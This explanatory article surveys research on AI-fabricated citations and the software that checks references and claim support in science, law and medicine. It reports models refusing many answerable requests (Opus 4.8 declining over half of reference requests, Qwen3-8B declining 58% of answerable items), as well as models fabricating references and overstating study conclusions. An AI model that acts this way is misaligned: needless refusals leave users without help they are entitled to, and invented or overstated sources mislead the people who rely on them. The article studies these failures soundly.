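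The generative models were mostly small and inexpensive, and Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning settings, so the best models available may do better. However, Demir also cites a study of twenty datasets in which training models to reason could make them worse at abstaining. The task is also easier than real research in one respect, because it lists "none of these" among the options. A model drafting a brief has to detect without that prompt that it has found nothing suitable.

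Law firms that can't send client documents to outside services could run such a check themselves. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on Jev's probabilities in about 90 minutes on one graphics card, and it then behaved much like Jev. Before training, Qwen3-8B picked a wrong holding in only 21.8% of the items without a right one, less often than any model in the table, but it also declined 58.1% of the answerable items.

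### Refusals in the biomedical test

Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models to fill in missing references, and only one declined often. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 52.1% of the time, explaining that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 14.9% of the time. Every other model refused less than 3% of the time, and most never did.

Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the test, 10.2%, but this rate is a share of all its responses, including refusals. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated. A user can use the first figure to estimate how many fabricated references they will receive for a given number of requests, and the second to judge how far to trust a reference the model gives. A model that refused 99 of 100 requests and fabricated a reference for the other would have a fabrication rate of 1%, even though every reference it gave was fabricated.

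The refusal rate is also needed to judge the drawbacks of caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely refused and fabricated 13.0% of the time, only 2.8 points more than Opus 4.8. By the rule above, avoiding those 2.8 fabrications is worth some 50 extra refusals only if a fabricated reference is about 18 times as bad as a refusal. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the wrong author lists common in Sonnet 4.5's references and counts every refusal as a harm, although declining may have been right for some passages.

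The rule also depends on people looking for the source after a refusal. Someone with a deadline may instead rephrase the request until the model answers, or try another model, which is easy because 24 of the 26 hardly ever refuse. Suppose a user sent 100 requests to Opus 4.8, then sent each one it refused to a model with the test's average fabrication rate, 55.4%. The user would end up with about 39 fabricated references, three times as many as from Sonnet 4.5 alone. This is only an illustration, and none of these studies observed what people do after a refusal.

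Frequent refusals could also make the remaining answers look safer than they are. After seeing a model decline several times, a user may reasonably assume that the answers it does give are reliable, and not check a reference that has about a one in five chance of being fabricated. A warning next to a doubtful reference would save the user from starting again, but Kalai and colleagues point out that some users ignore such warnings, and withholding the answer may be better for them.

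## Software that checks whether a reference exists

Looking up a reference is a more direct test of whether it exists than measuring how confident a model was when it wrote the reference. Citation checkers automate the lookup by searching catalogues for each entry in a bibliography and flagging those they can't confirm. A person still has to examine the flagged entries, so a checker saves time only if enough of its flags are right.

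### From a file to a verdict

A checker must first extract the references from the file. This is easy with BibTeX, a plain-text format that labels each entry's title, authors and year. Extracting them from a PDF is harder, because converting it to text introduces errors like those behind the 17% rate that İlter later withdrew.

The software then splits each reference into fields. Some checkers use a language model for this step, which makes the results less stable. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) evaluates one such tool and reports that its output varies from run to run.

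If the reference has an identifier, the checker looks it up and compares the registered record with the reference's fields. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes how Reizinger's free checker, bibtex-updater, does this. The tool treats a DOI as dead only if the DOI system rejects it, because publishers' websites often block automated visits to pages that exist. It also flags impossible years, such as one in the future, before it searches any database.

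The next step is a search by title and author. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free web tool of the same name that requests the three best candidates from Crossref and, if there are none, searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. If the best candidate scores below 70 out of 100, or any detail doesn't match, the tool queries Semantic Scholar and a third index, OpenAlex. No single index is enough. Crossref covers more than 140 million works but may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. OpenAlex has the broadest coverage, but the quality of its records varies.

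To compare titles, CheckIfExist removes punctuation and counts the single-character edits that turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer title

Comparing titles by similarity can lead a checker to accept a false reference or reject a real one. An example in HALLMARK changes the title "Attention Is All You Need" to "Attention Is All You Want". The two versions differ in four of 21 characters, not counting spaces, so they are 81% similar. A real reference that shortens "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" to "Self-Refine" would score only 22%. No single threshold accepts the shortened title and rejects the altered one, so checkers need extra rules for subtitles. They also need to compare authors, because a fabricated reference can carry a real title.

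CheckIfExist measures the share of the real authors' surnames that appear in the reference. When the title matches well and the authors don't, it computes

confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

A reference with an exact title but an entirely invented author list scores 100 − 50 = 50, before further deductions for the mismatch. The tool also compares the author lists from the three databases, and its published pseudocode treats any author missing from even one of them as potentially fabricated. Taken literally, that rule would flag every author of a real paper that is missing from OpenAlex.

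Finally, the checker returns a verdict, which is usually some version of "confirmed", "mismatch" or "not found".

### Why neither answer is final

"Not found" can mean that the reference is invented, that the indexes don't cover the work, or that the search failed. New papers are especially likely to be missing, because Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex take weeks or months to add new preprints. Failed searches are also common. When Kim and colleagues ran a checker without proper access keys and pacing, 53.7% of entries had at least one lookup that never finished. With keys and slower requests, this fell to 10.0%, and the run took less than half as long because the software spent less time on retries. A checker that treats a failed search as evidence that a paper doesn't exist can flag real references as fabricated whenever a database is down. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*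 (2026), which proposes low-cost checks for student dissertations, recommends sending failed references to a person and never rejecting them automatically.

A working identifier is also little proof that a reference is genuine. Kim and colleagues evaluated a baseline checker that tested only whether each DOI resolved, and it caught 21.8% of bad references. Many bad references had a working DOI or none at all. A missing DOI is not evidence of fabrication, since more than half of the genuine entries also lacked one.

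Comparing authors should expose a chimeric reference with a correct identifier, but only if the search finds the right record. In İlter's corrected audit, automated author comparison flagged two of the nine chimeric references. For five of the other seven, the title search found no match whose authors the software could compare.

### Five checkers on 104 references

Badalova and Mayr tried five free checkers on the 104 references in three documents. They had gone through every reference by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong authors, dead identifiers and works they could not trace.

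| Checker | Problems caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues used to audit NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers, missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the genuine ones. HalRef did no better than chance, flagging 73% of the problem references and 75% of the genuine ones. Flagging all 104 references would have been right 32% of the time.

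The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document. It may also be unfair to some of the tools. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of the ACL conferences, and HalluCiteChecker searches only local copies of three computer-science databases, so either could fail on other documents. But users will try the tools on those documents too, and there were too many false alarms to dismiss.

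Tests that include only fabricated references can't reveal this problem, because a checker that flagged everything would get a perfect score. *Hallucination Detector* acknowledges this limit in its own test, which used the 100 references on GPTZero's NeurIPS list.

### CiteAudit, on clean and messy references

*CiteAudit* describes a more elaborate checker made up of several programs, most of them built on language models. One reads the references from the PDF. Another looks for each reference in a store of those that have already passed. If it isn't there, a third searches Google and opens the top results, and a model checks whether the title, authors, venue and identifier are consistent with those pages. The rules are strict about titles but allow for different ways of writing names and the usual differences between a preprint and its published version. References that fail go to a slower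 program that fetches records from Google Scholar and publishers' sites, and the model checks them again.

To save time, the software stores past references and accepts a new one without a search if its numerical representation is similar enough to a stored one. The cutoff is 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A chimeric reference that closely copies a verified one might therefore be accepted.

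The researchers built two test sets. One combined 3,586 clean bibliographic records with 2,500 fakes made by altering such records. The other had 2,889 genuine references and 467 bad ones from real manuscripts, with their missing fields and odd formatting.

| Checker | Genuine flagged, clean set | Genuine flagged, real manuscripts | Bad references caught, real manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 3.8% | 5.2% | 95.1% |
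| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2% | 14.3% | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% | 74.7% |
| GPTZero | 17.4% | 47.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 47.7% | 78.4% |

CiteAudit did best on real manuscripts, catching 444 of the 467 bad references but flagging 149 genuine ones. The paper also argues that its artificial fakes are a good stand-in for real ones, because GPTZero caught 72.4% of each. That result supports using artificial fakes to measure detection, but it isn't evidence about false alarms, which differed enormously between the two sets. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the clean records but nearly half of the genuine references from manuscripts, so a conference that chose a checker from the clean test would have been badly misled about false alarms.

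*CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) reran CiteAudit with other models in place of Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.6 Luna, CiteAudit caught 361 bad references and flagged 120 genuine ones. With a small open model, it caught only 222 bad references and flagged 379 genuine ones. CiteAudit's design alone therefore doesn't explain its published result.

Their own checker distinguishes evidence that contradicts a reference from evidence that is missing. For example, a database record that lists no venue can neither confirm nor refute the venue in the reference. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, and a model handles the rest. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the checker caught 378 of the 467 bad references and wrongly flagged 54 genuine ones, or 1.9% of all genuine references. When the researchers gave the same model the same evidence but asked for a single overall judgment, its combined score for precision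 and detection fell by about 20 points out of 100.

The checker also tries to identify the work that the author meant. Tong and colleagues traced 252 of 423 bad references to a unique real source, and in 185 of those only the listed authors were wrong. This fits the evidence that models get author lists wrong more often than titles. For about three-quarters of the 423, the software either identified the right source or correctly found that none could be identified. Showing the real record next to the reference lets a reviewer see the error in seconds.

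### Three weaknesses that HALLMARK found

HALLMARK is a collection of 2,526 BibTeX entries for testing citation checkers. Of these, 1,036 are genuine, and the others each contain one of 14 types of error, from a dead DOI to a title that differs from the real one by a word. Kim and colleagues created most of the errors artificially, and only 108 entries are fabrications from real documents. They tested a DOI lookup and 12 language models, which answered from memory, on 1,119 of the entries. False-positive rates ranged from 0.043 for the DOI lookup to 0.702 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which flagged most of the entries it was given.

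Giving a model access to databases made it catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 78.1% of bad entries from memory and wrongly flagged 12.7% of genuine ones. When it could call bibtex-updater up to five times per entry, these figures rose to 99.0% and 43.1%. Kim and colleagues found that models with such tools tend to flag an entry as soon as one lookup returns nothing. To isolate the effect, they searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every title and applied different rules to the same results:

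| Rule | Bad entries caught | Genuine entries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Flagging a reference only when none of the three databases has a match eliminates most false alarms, but it misses every bad reference that uses a real paper's title. So a checker also has to flag references whose details contradict a record it has found.

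Models that check references from memory have particular trouble with recent papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.7, which has newer training data, wrongly flagged about 7% in both periods. But none of the 18 checkers and combinations that Kim and colleagues examined handled the newest papers well, and 15 of them flagged all 35 genuine preprints from February 2026. In a separate test on biomedical papers from 2026, the models gave the date as a reason for 89% of their false alarms, saying for instance that 2026 was "in the future".

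Telling the models to answer "uncertain" about papers that might be too new helped only some of them. GPT-5.1 stopped raising false alarms on recent papers, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the recent entries and 53% of the older ones. Searching live databases works better, but it still misses some new papers because they take time to appear there.

False alarms also affect some authors more than others. On average, the 18 checkers flagged 44% of genuine papers from the machine learning conference ICML, compared with 9% from the computer vision conference CVPR, probably because none of the ICML entries had a DOI and all of the CVPR entries did. Researchers whose fields rely on venues without DOIs can expect more accusations for equally careful work.

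The remaining weakness is low precision when fabrications are rare, which follows from arithmetic and affects every checker.

### How many flags are right

Precision depends on the detection rate d, the false-positive rate f and the prevalence π, the share of references that are fabricated:

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

In September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 90.6% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of genuine ones. If it checked 1,000 references, of which 2% were fabricated, it would catch 18 of the 20 fabrications but also flag 151 of the 980 genuine references, so only about 11% of its flags would be right. The second column below assumes that 35% of references are fabricated, which is close to the rate for the 2026 models in the biomedical gap-filling test.

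| Per 1,000 references | 2% fabricated | 35% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications caught | 18 | 317 |
| Fabrications missed | 2 | 33 |
| False alarms | 151 | 100 |
| Precision | 11% | 76% |
| Fabricated share of the references that pass | 0.2% | 5.6% |

The second column applies to an author who pastes 30 references from a chatbot. The checker would raise about 13 flags, three of them false, and someone who knows the field can settle those quickly. The references that pass are a greater concern, because about one in 18 of them is still fabricated.

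Kim and colleagues estimate that NeurIPS receives about 10,000 submissions with 50 references each. If 2% of those references were fabricated, this checker would raise roughly 75,000 false alarms, which would take more than 6,000 hours to clear at five minutes each. The true prevalence is probably lower than 2%. At the 0.14% that İlter found in survey papers, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A conference therefore needs a very low false-positive rate, even if that means missing some fabrications, while an author can tolerate more false alarms to catch more fabrications.

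Both rates in the formula can also change over time. In May, under the same model name and with the same prompt, Opus 4.7 had a detection rate of 0.752 and a false-positive rate of 0.072. At 2% prevalence, its precision would have been about 18%. A conference that tested the model in May and used it in September would have got twice as many false alarms as it had planned for. Detection also depends on which model produced the fabrications. On a set of real ChatGPT citations, Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the bad ones from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4, which invented fewer papers outright and more often garbled real ones.

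### The two-stage checker

The best result on HALLMARK came from a two-stage checker. First, bibtex-updater examines every entry and confirms or refutes those it can. The rest go to a language model that can run up to five lookups, and any entry that neither stage resolves counts as flagged. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the checker caught 99.0% of bad entries and flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. If 2% of entries were bad, about 35% of its flags would be right. On a second set of entries, it flagged 5.8% of genuine ones, which would lower the share of correct flags to about 26%.

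Kim and colleagues call these figures an upper bound, because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and the error types partly mirror the tool's own checks. They also included a genuine paper in the benchmark only if at least two databases listed its title. Real bibliographies contain works that no database lists, and these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

The language model, Sonnet, appears to have contributed very little to this result. The first stage sent it 237 of the 1,119 entries, of which it flagged 151, left 84 unresolved and cleared two. Flagging all 237 without using the model would have produced almost the same rates.

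The second stage was more useful on biomedical papers, where bibtex-updater could not decide on 71% of the genuine entries. Sonnet resolved all of them, but the combined false-positive rate was 18.9%. A second stage seems most valuable when the first often fails to find real papers.

The ranking also depends on what counts as an error. In four of the 14 types, the citation describes a real work inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference. If flagging one of these counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone outperforms the two-stage checker.

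### Looking up court decisions

Legal citations are simpler to check in some ways. A lawyer can enter a reporter citation in Westlaw or CourtListener and see which decision it leads to. CourtListener also has a tool that finds all the citations in a block of text and looks them up, which helps people who can't afford a Westlaw subscription.

An empty search result is stronger evidence of a wrong citation in law than in science. Each printed volume of the Federal Reporter has fixed pages, so if a database holds the full volume and no decision starts at the cited page, the citation is wrong. The error could still be a typo, so the next step is to search for the case by name. An empty result is much weaker evidence for unpublished decisions, which lawyers often cite by docket number or Westlaw number, because CourtListener may lack a decision that is on Westlaw or in the court's own records.

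When a lookup finds a decision, someone must also check that its name matches the one cited. That comparison exposes ChatGPT's grand jury citation. Software that turns every valid volume and page number into a link can make such a citation look more reliable than it would in plain text. Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally created such links for invented cases.

Comparing names would have exposed *Varghese* in a minute. It would not have helped with the *Farris* brief, which misquoted real authorities.

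## Checking whether a source supports the claim

A checker needs only the reference to tell whether a source exists, but it also needs the citing sentence and the source's text to tell whether the source supports the claim. It has to isolate the claim, find the most relevant passage in the source, and judge whether that passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not address it.

All three steps can be difficult. A single sentence may make several claims. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sentence stating that, among people with a gene variant that can cause iron overload, 28.4% of the men and 1.2% of the women have a documented disease related to the overload. A source could support one figure and not the other, so their software splits the sentence in two. It is also often unclear which source a writer meant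 for which statement, especially when the links come at the end of a paragraph. Wu and colleagues therefore compared every statement in an answer with every source the answer gave.

The source may also support only part of a claim. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, give an example in which a summary of sworn testimony values a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited lines give the amount but don't mention life insurance. Their software rates this citation as accurate but insufficient, which is more useful to a lawyer than a yes or no.

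### A court decision and a drug trial

*Fletcher v. District of Columbia* is a real decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. One brief cited it for the rule that members of the US Parole Commission can be sued under Section 1983, a civil rights law, when they act under the D.C. Revitalization Act. To make a test item, Liu and colleagues replaced the act in that claim with the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The case name and volume number still match, and the decision does concern those officials and Section 1983, so a reader has to find the passage on where the commissioners' powers come from to catch the error. A lawyer might become suspicious sooner, because the Eighth Amendment limits what officials may do and gives them no powers.

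The medical example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that once-weekly treatment, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients.

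That summary makes at least two claims, that dulaglutide is effective and that it is safe. The trial supports "effective" only for two doses, over half a year, compared with a placebo. The conclusion doesn't address safety. A checker that tested only whether the paper was about dulaglutide working in young people would pass the whole sentence.

### Five kinds of error in legal briefs

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a 1,300-item test of legal checking software. A thousand items are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, with errors inserted in half. The other 300 are older language models' statements of what a case decided. Only 42 of these were correct when the researchers checked them against Westlaw.

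They gave several models a set of tools for searching CourtListener and the web and for reading decisions, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model work through a task, with Claude Opus 4.8. The last two columns show the share of errors each system found:

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Invented volume, series and page | 100% | 93.5% |
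| Name and number don't match | Swapped one of them for another case's | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Gave an earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Replaced a word or two with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented decision | Altered the holding, or used a model's wrong one | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Overall, GPT-5 had a detection rate of 84.4%, compared with 58.2% without the tools. But its precision was only 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude Code found fewer errors, 62.8%, with a precision of 76.1%. Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score:

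F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

This gives 55.0% for GPT-5 and 68.8% for Claude Code. A lawyer about to file a brief may still prefer GPT-5 despite its false alarms. Precision would be lower for both in ordinary briefs, where far fewer citations are wrong.

Checking citations this way is slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps on excerpts that contained a median of two citations, and it hit the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts. In 39.7% of all excerpts, it looked up the same citation more than once, usually after an unsuccessful search. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking it at the same pace would take thousands of steps.

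The software did find more than ten small errors that the original lawyers had made and not caught before filing. One brief cited volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports instead of volume 567.

### What a checker can't open

Wrong page numbers were hard to catch partly because free copies of decisions often have no page numbers. The numbers come from commercial publishers' volumes, and for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis provide them. About a fifth of the decisions the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A checker that reads a copy without page numbers can confirm that a quotation is in the decision, but not which page it is on.

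The test set also contained 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. The better systems searched other sources. GPT-5 couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished decision with a Westlaw number, but a web search found another court document that cited the same number. Claude Code tended to search for a decision's text, which avoids false alarms but leaves the citation number unchecked.

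People without a subscription have the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' records system charges by the page and that commercial services can cost up to $100 per query. CourtListener is free but doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. Someone representing themselves may be able to confirm that a case exists but have no affordable way to check the cited page or whether a later court overruled the decision.

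Court decisions can be made free to read, as they are in Canada, where the CanLII database covers all the country's courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge couldn't reasonably say the same about US cases. Free access doesn't establish whether a decision supports a claim, but a person or program needs it to start checking.

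### Judging a claim with the decision in hand

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave each model the full text of a decision and one claim about it, so the model did not have to find the decision itself. The model had to say whether the decision supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain it. The 3,396 claims concern 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and imitate the short explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense".

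Gemini 3 Flash did best of the seven models, at 97% accuracy, and only one model scored below 90%. Gemini 3 Flash also appears to have written the claims, which may have helped it. Still, these results are much better than those on LePhantomCite. Some of the difference must come from the easier format, since the models were given one claim at a time and didn't have to pick it out of a paragraph. The rest suggests that models judge support fairly well once they have the right text, and that finding the text is a large part of the difficulty.

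The seven models wrongly marked 15.4% of the claims missing from a decision as supported, compared with 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted. A model can catch a contradiction by finding one conflicting sentence, but it has to check the whole decision to tell that a claim is missing. The models did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the court had never cited. Their average accuracy on these was 72%, and Llama 3.3 70B got only 24% right.

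Some of the errors are debatable. In one decision, a court upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law. The claim described the crime as leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. That is what the section covers, but the decision doesn't contain that description. Demir and Canbaz count the claim as missing from the source, but models often accepted it, and many lawyers would too. The strict rule is reasonable because a model that fills gaps from its own knowledge will sometimes fill them wrongly. But because of this rule, the 15.4% figure probably overstates how often these models would mislead a lawyer.

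The seven models mostly failed on different claims, and all seven failed on only eight of the 3,396. Asking several models and examining where they disagree should therefore catch many of the errors.

### A source with the right standing

A legal source can match the writer's claim exactly and still be the wrong one to cite, for example because the passage comes from a dissent or from a court whose decisions don't bind the judge. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that evaluations should test whether an authority licenses the claim. To license it, the authority must exist, support the claim, apply in the relevant jurisdiction and to the user's situation, be current, and carry as much weight as the writer gives it.

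Whether a source supports a claim can depend on the facts of the case. For example, advice that a user has 30 days to appeal could be right if the user lost to a private company but wrong if they lost to a federal agency, even with the same citation. So a checker needs to know the parties, the court and the date, which may all be missing from the sentence it is checking.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose seven labels in place of the usual two or three. A source can support a claim directly, support it by inference, support it in part, contradict it, or not address it. The source can also be out of scope because it comes from the wrong place or time, or the law can be unsettled. The traffic conviction would fit "by inference". They tried the labels on 42 pairs of claims and authorities, taken from 18 short answers they wrote themselves to bring out these problems. The test shows that people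 can apply the labels, but not how often real systems fail.

Demir and Canbaz tested real models on several kinds of contradiction, including claims that credited the majority's holding to a dissenting judge, or the reverse. Average accuracy on these claims was 86%, the lowest for any kind, compared with 96% for claims that reversed the outcome of the case. This is some evidence that models detect errors about what a court decided more easily than errors about who was speaking.

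Medicine has a similar requirement. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Adequacy depends on factors such as the study's design, when it was done, and which patients it covered. For example, a small study in adults may support the claim it is cited for but still be a poor basis for treating a child.

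### Medical answers and the pages they cite

The best-known medical test is SourceCheckup, the system that splits answers into statements. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven models on 800 questions, with 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

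GPT-4 did the judging, so the figures depend on its accuracy. In the 2024 version of the study, three doctors also judged 284 of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time. That comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is more consistent than any one doctor's. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors between 81% and 88% of the time, which is still about as often as they agreed with one another. The doctors disagreed on roughly one pair in seven, which also limits how accurate any such check can be.

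In the 2024 version, GPT-4 with web search also left about 30% of its statements unsupported. But more than 20% of its answers gave no sources at all, and every statement in those answers counted as unsupported. If those answers were of average length, they account for about two-thirds of the unsupported statements, and only about 13% of the statements in the other answers lacked support. A missing source is a fault, but readers can see it, so it misleads them less than a source that doesn't support the claim.

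The kind of question also mattered a good deal. Questions based on Mayo Clinic pages can often be answered from a single page, and the same system fully supported close to 80% of its answers to them. For questions based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, it fully supported around 30%.

All these models are old. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports better results for somewhat newer ones. In 75 answers to questions about cancer research papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false or distorted statements, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven. With only 75 answers, a true error rate of up to about 4% could still produce no errors. The task was also easier because the models were given the papers and didn't have to choose sources for their own claims.

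### Conclusions broader than the evidence

The dulaglutide summary drops the limits on the study's result, which is the most common way a summary departs from a study. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it left out how many or which people it applied to, changed the result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

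In the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 of the summaries did, an excess of 45 percentage points. The excess depended on the model and, surprisingly, on whether the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies:

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 points | 73 points |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 points | 60 points |
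| DeepSeek | 26 points | 67 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 points | 4 points |

Asking for accuracy made overly broad conclusions a worse problem in every model tested this way except Claude, and nobody knows why. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may draw broad conclusions in the first place because they overestimate the credibility of sweeping scientific statements.

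Some broad conclusions are more misleading than others. One summary counted against a model because it said that coffee "does not" significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract said that it "did not", but few readers would be misled by that. A more worrying example comes from a trial of a procedure that turns deep veins into arteries in patients at risk of losing a leg. The researchers concluded that the procedure was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called it "safe and effective", even though a successfully performed operation may not help the patient.

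Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for the same fault in current systems that read many sources and write a long report. For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for evidence in its favor and another for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1, for a fair account of the evidence, to 5. These are the results on one of their four sets of questions:

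| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

One report concluded that building images out of tokens, as a language model builds text, looked more promising than the older diffusion method. It cited the paper on Emu3, which builds images this way. In that paper, people preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a diffusion model, but Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test. A checker that asks whether the paper supports the conclusion will find the first result and answer yes. It will notice the lower score only if it also looks for evidence against the conclusion.

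That search for contrary evidence may make the scores somewhat harsh, since almost any general conclusion has an exception somewhere in its sources. This is less likely to explain the differences between systems. How much a system reads doesn't seem to explain them either, because Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and its conclusions were still among the least overstated.

### How often people get it wrong

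People misreport sources too, and researchers have measured how often since the 1980s. They call such a mistake a quotation error, even when the writer paraphrases. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one early example, authors stated that a memory disorder leaves short-term memory intact and cited sources that never mentioned the disorder. A minor error is a slip such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

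*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error and 11.9% a major one. The update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covers 46 studies and some 32,000 quotations, and estimates the rates at 16.9% and 8.0%. The estimates fell because the method changed, not because authors became more careful. Articles often cite the same reference more than once, and the update accounts for this, while the original studies did not. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the older studies in the same way, the overall error rate was 17.0%. They found no trend in error rates over four decades.

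About one quotation in twelve in the medical literature had no support in its source, mostly before anyone used a chatbot. The nearest figure for AI is the 30% for GPT-4o with web search, or perhaps 13% for the earlier GPT-4 system when it cited anything. SourceCheckup is also more lenient than the human studies, because it passes a statement if any source in the answer supports it, while the human reviewers checked the source the author had attached. Those models were therefore probably worse than human authors, by a factor of perhaps two to four. Invented sources also predate AI. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "occasionally even imaginary".

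One study, by Peters and Chin-Yee, directly compared how often experts and models overstate conclusions. It had models summarize 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not measurably broader than the originals, but the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. However, the experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

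Baethge and Jergas say that, in their experience, checking a quotation against its source is often straightforward. If so, an error rate that has held steady since the 1980s suggests that many authors don't check.

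## What people check when time is short

Researchers may not act on a warning even when a tool has done much of the checking for them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool on 26 researchers at NASA. PaperTrail splits a model's answer and the papers behind it into separate claims, matches the two sets, and marks any claim in the answer that has no match in the papers. It also shows what the answer left out. They compared it with an interface that had ordinary source links, which opened the quoted passage.

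Each researcher edited one draft using PaperTrail and another using ordinary links. A model had written both drafts, each about 300 words long, about papers on Mars exploration. The researchers' average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 after using PaperTrail and 4.22 after using the ordinary links. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores, was 0.44, a small to medium effect. But they edited no more with PaperTrail. On a scale where 1 means an untouched draft, the edited drafts averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary links.

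More than half of the participants named lack of time as an obstacle. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the software was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Lack of time is a plausible explanation, but everyone had the same time limit, so the study can't show that more time would have led to more editing. PaperTrail was also harder to use, with an average usability score of 4.48 compared with 5.05, and learning it took some of the time.

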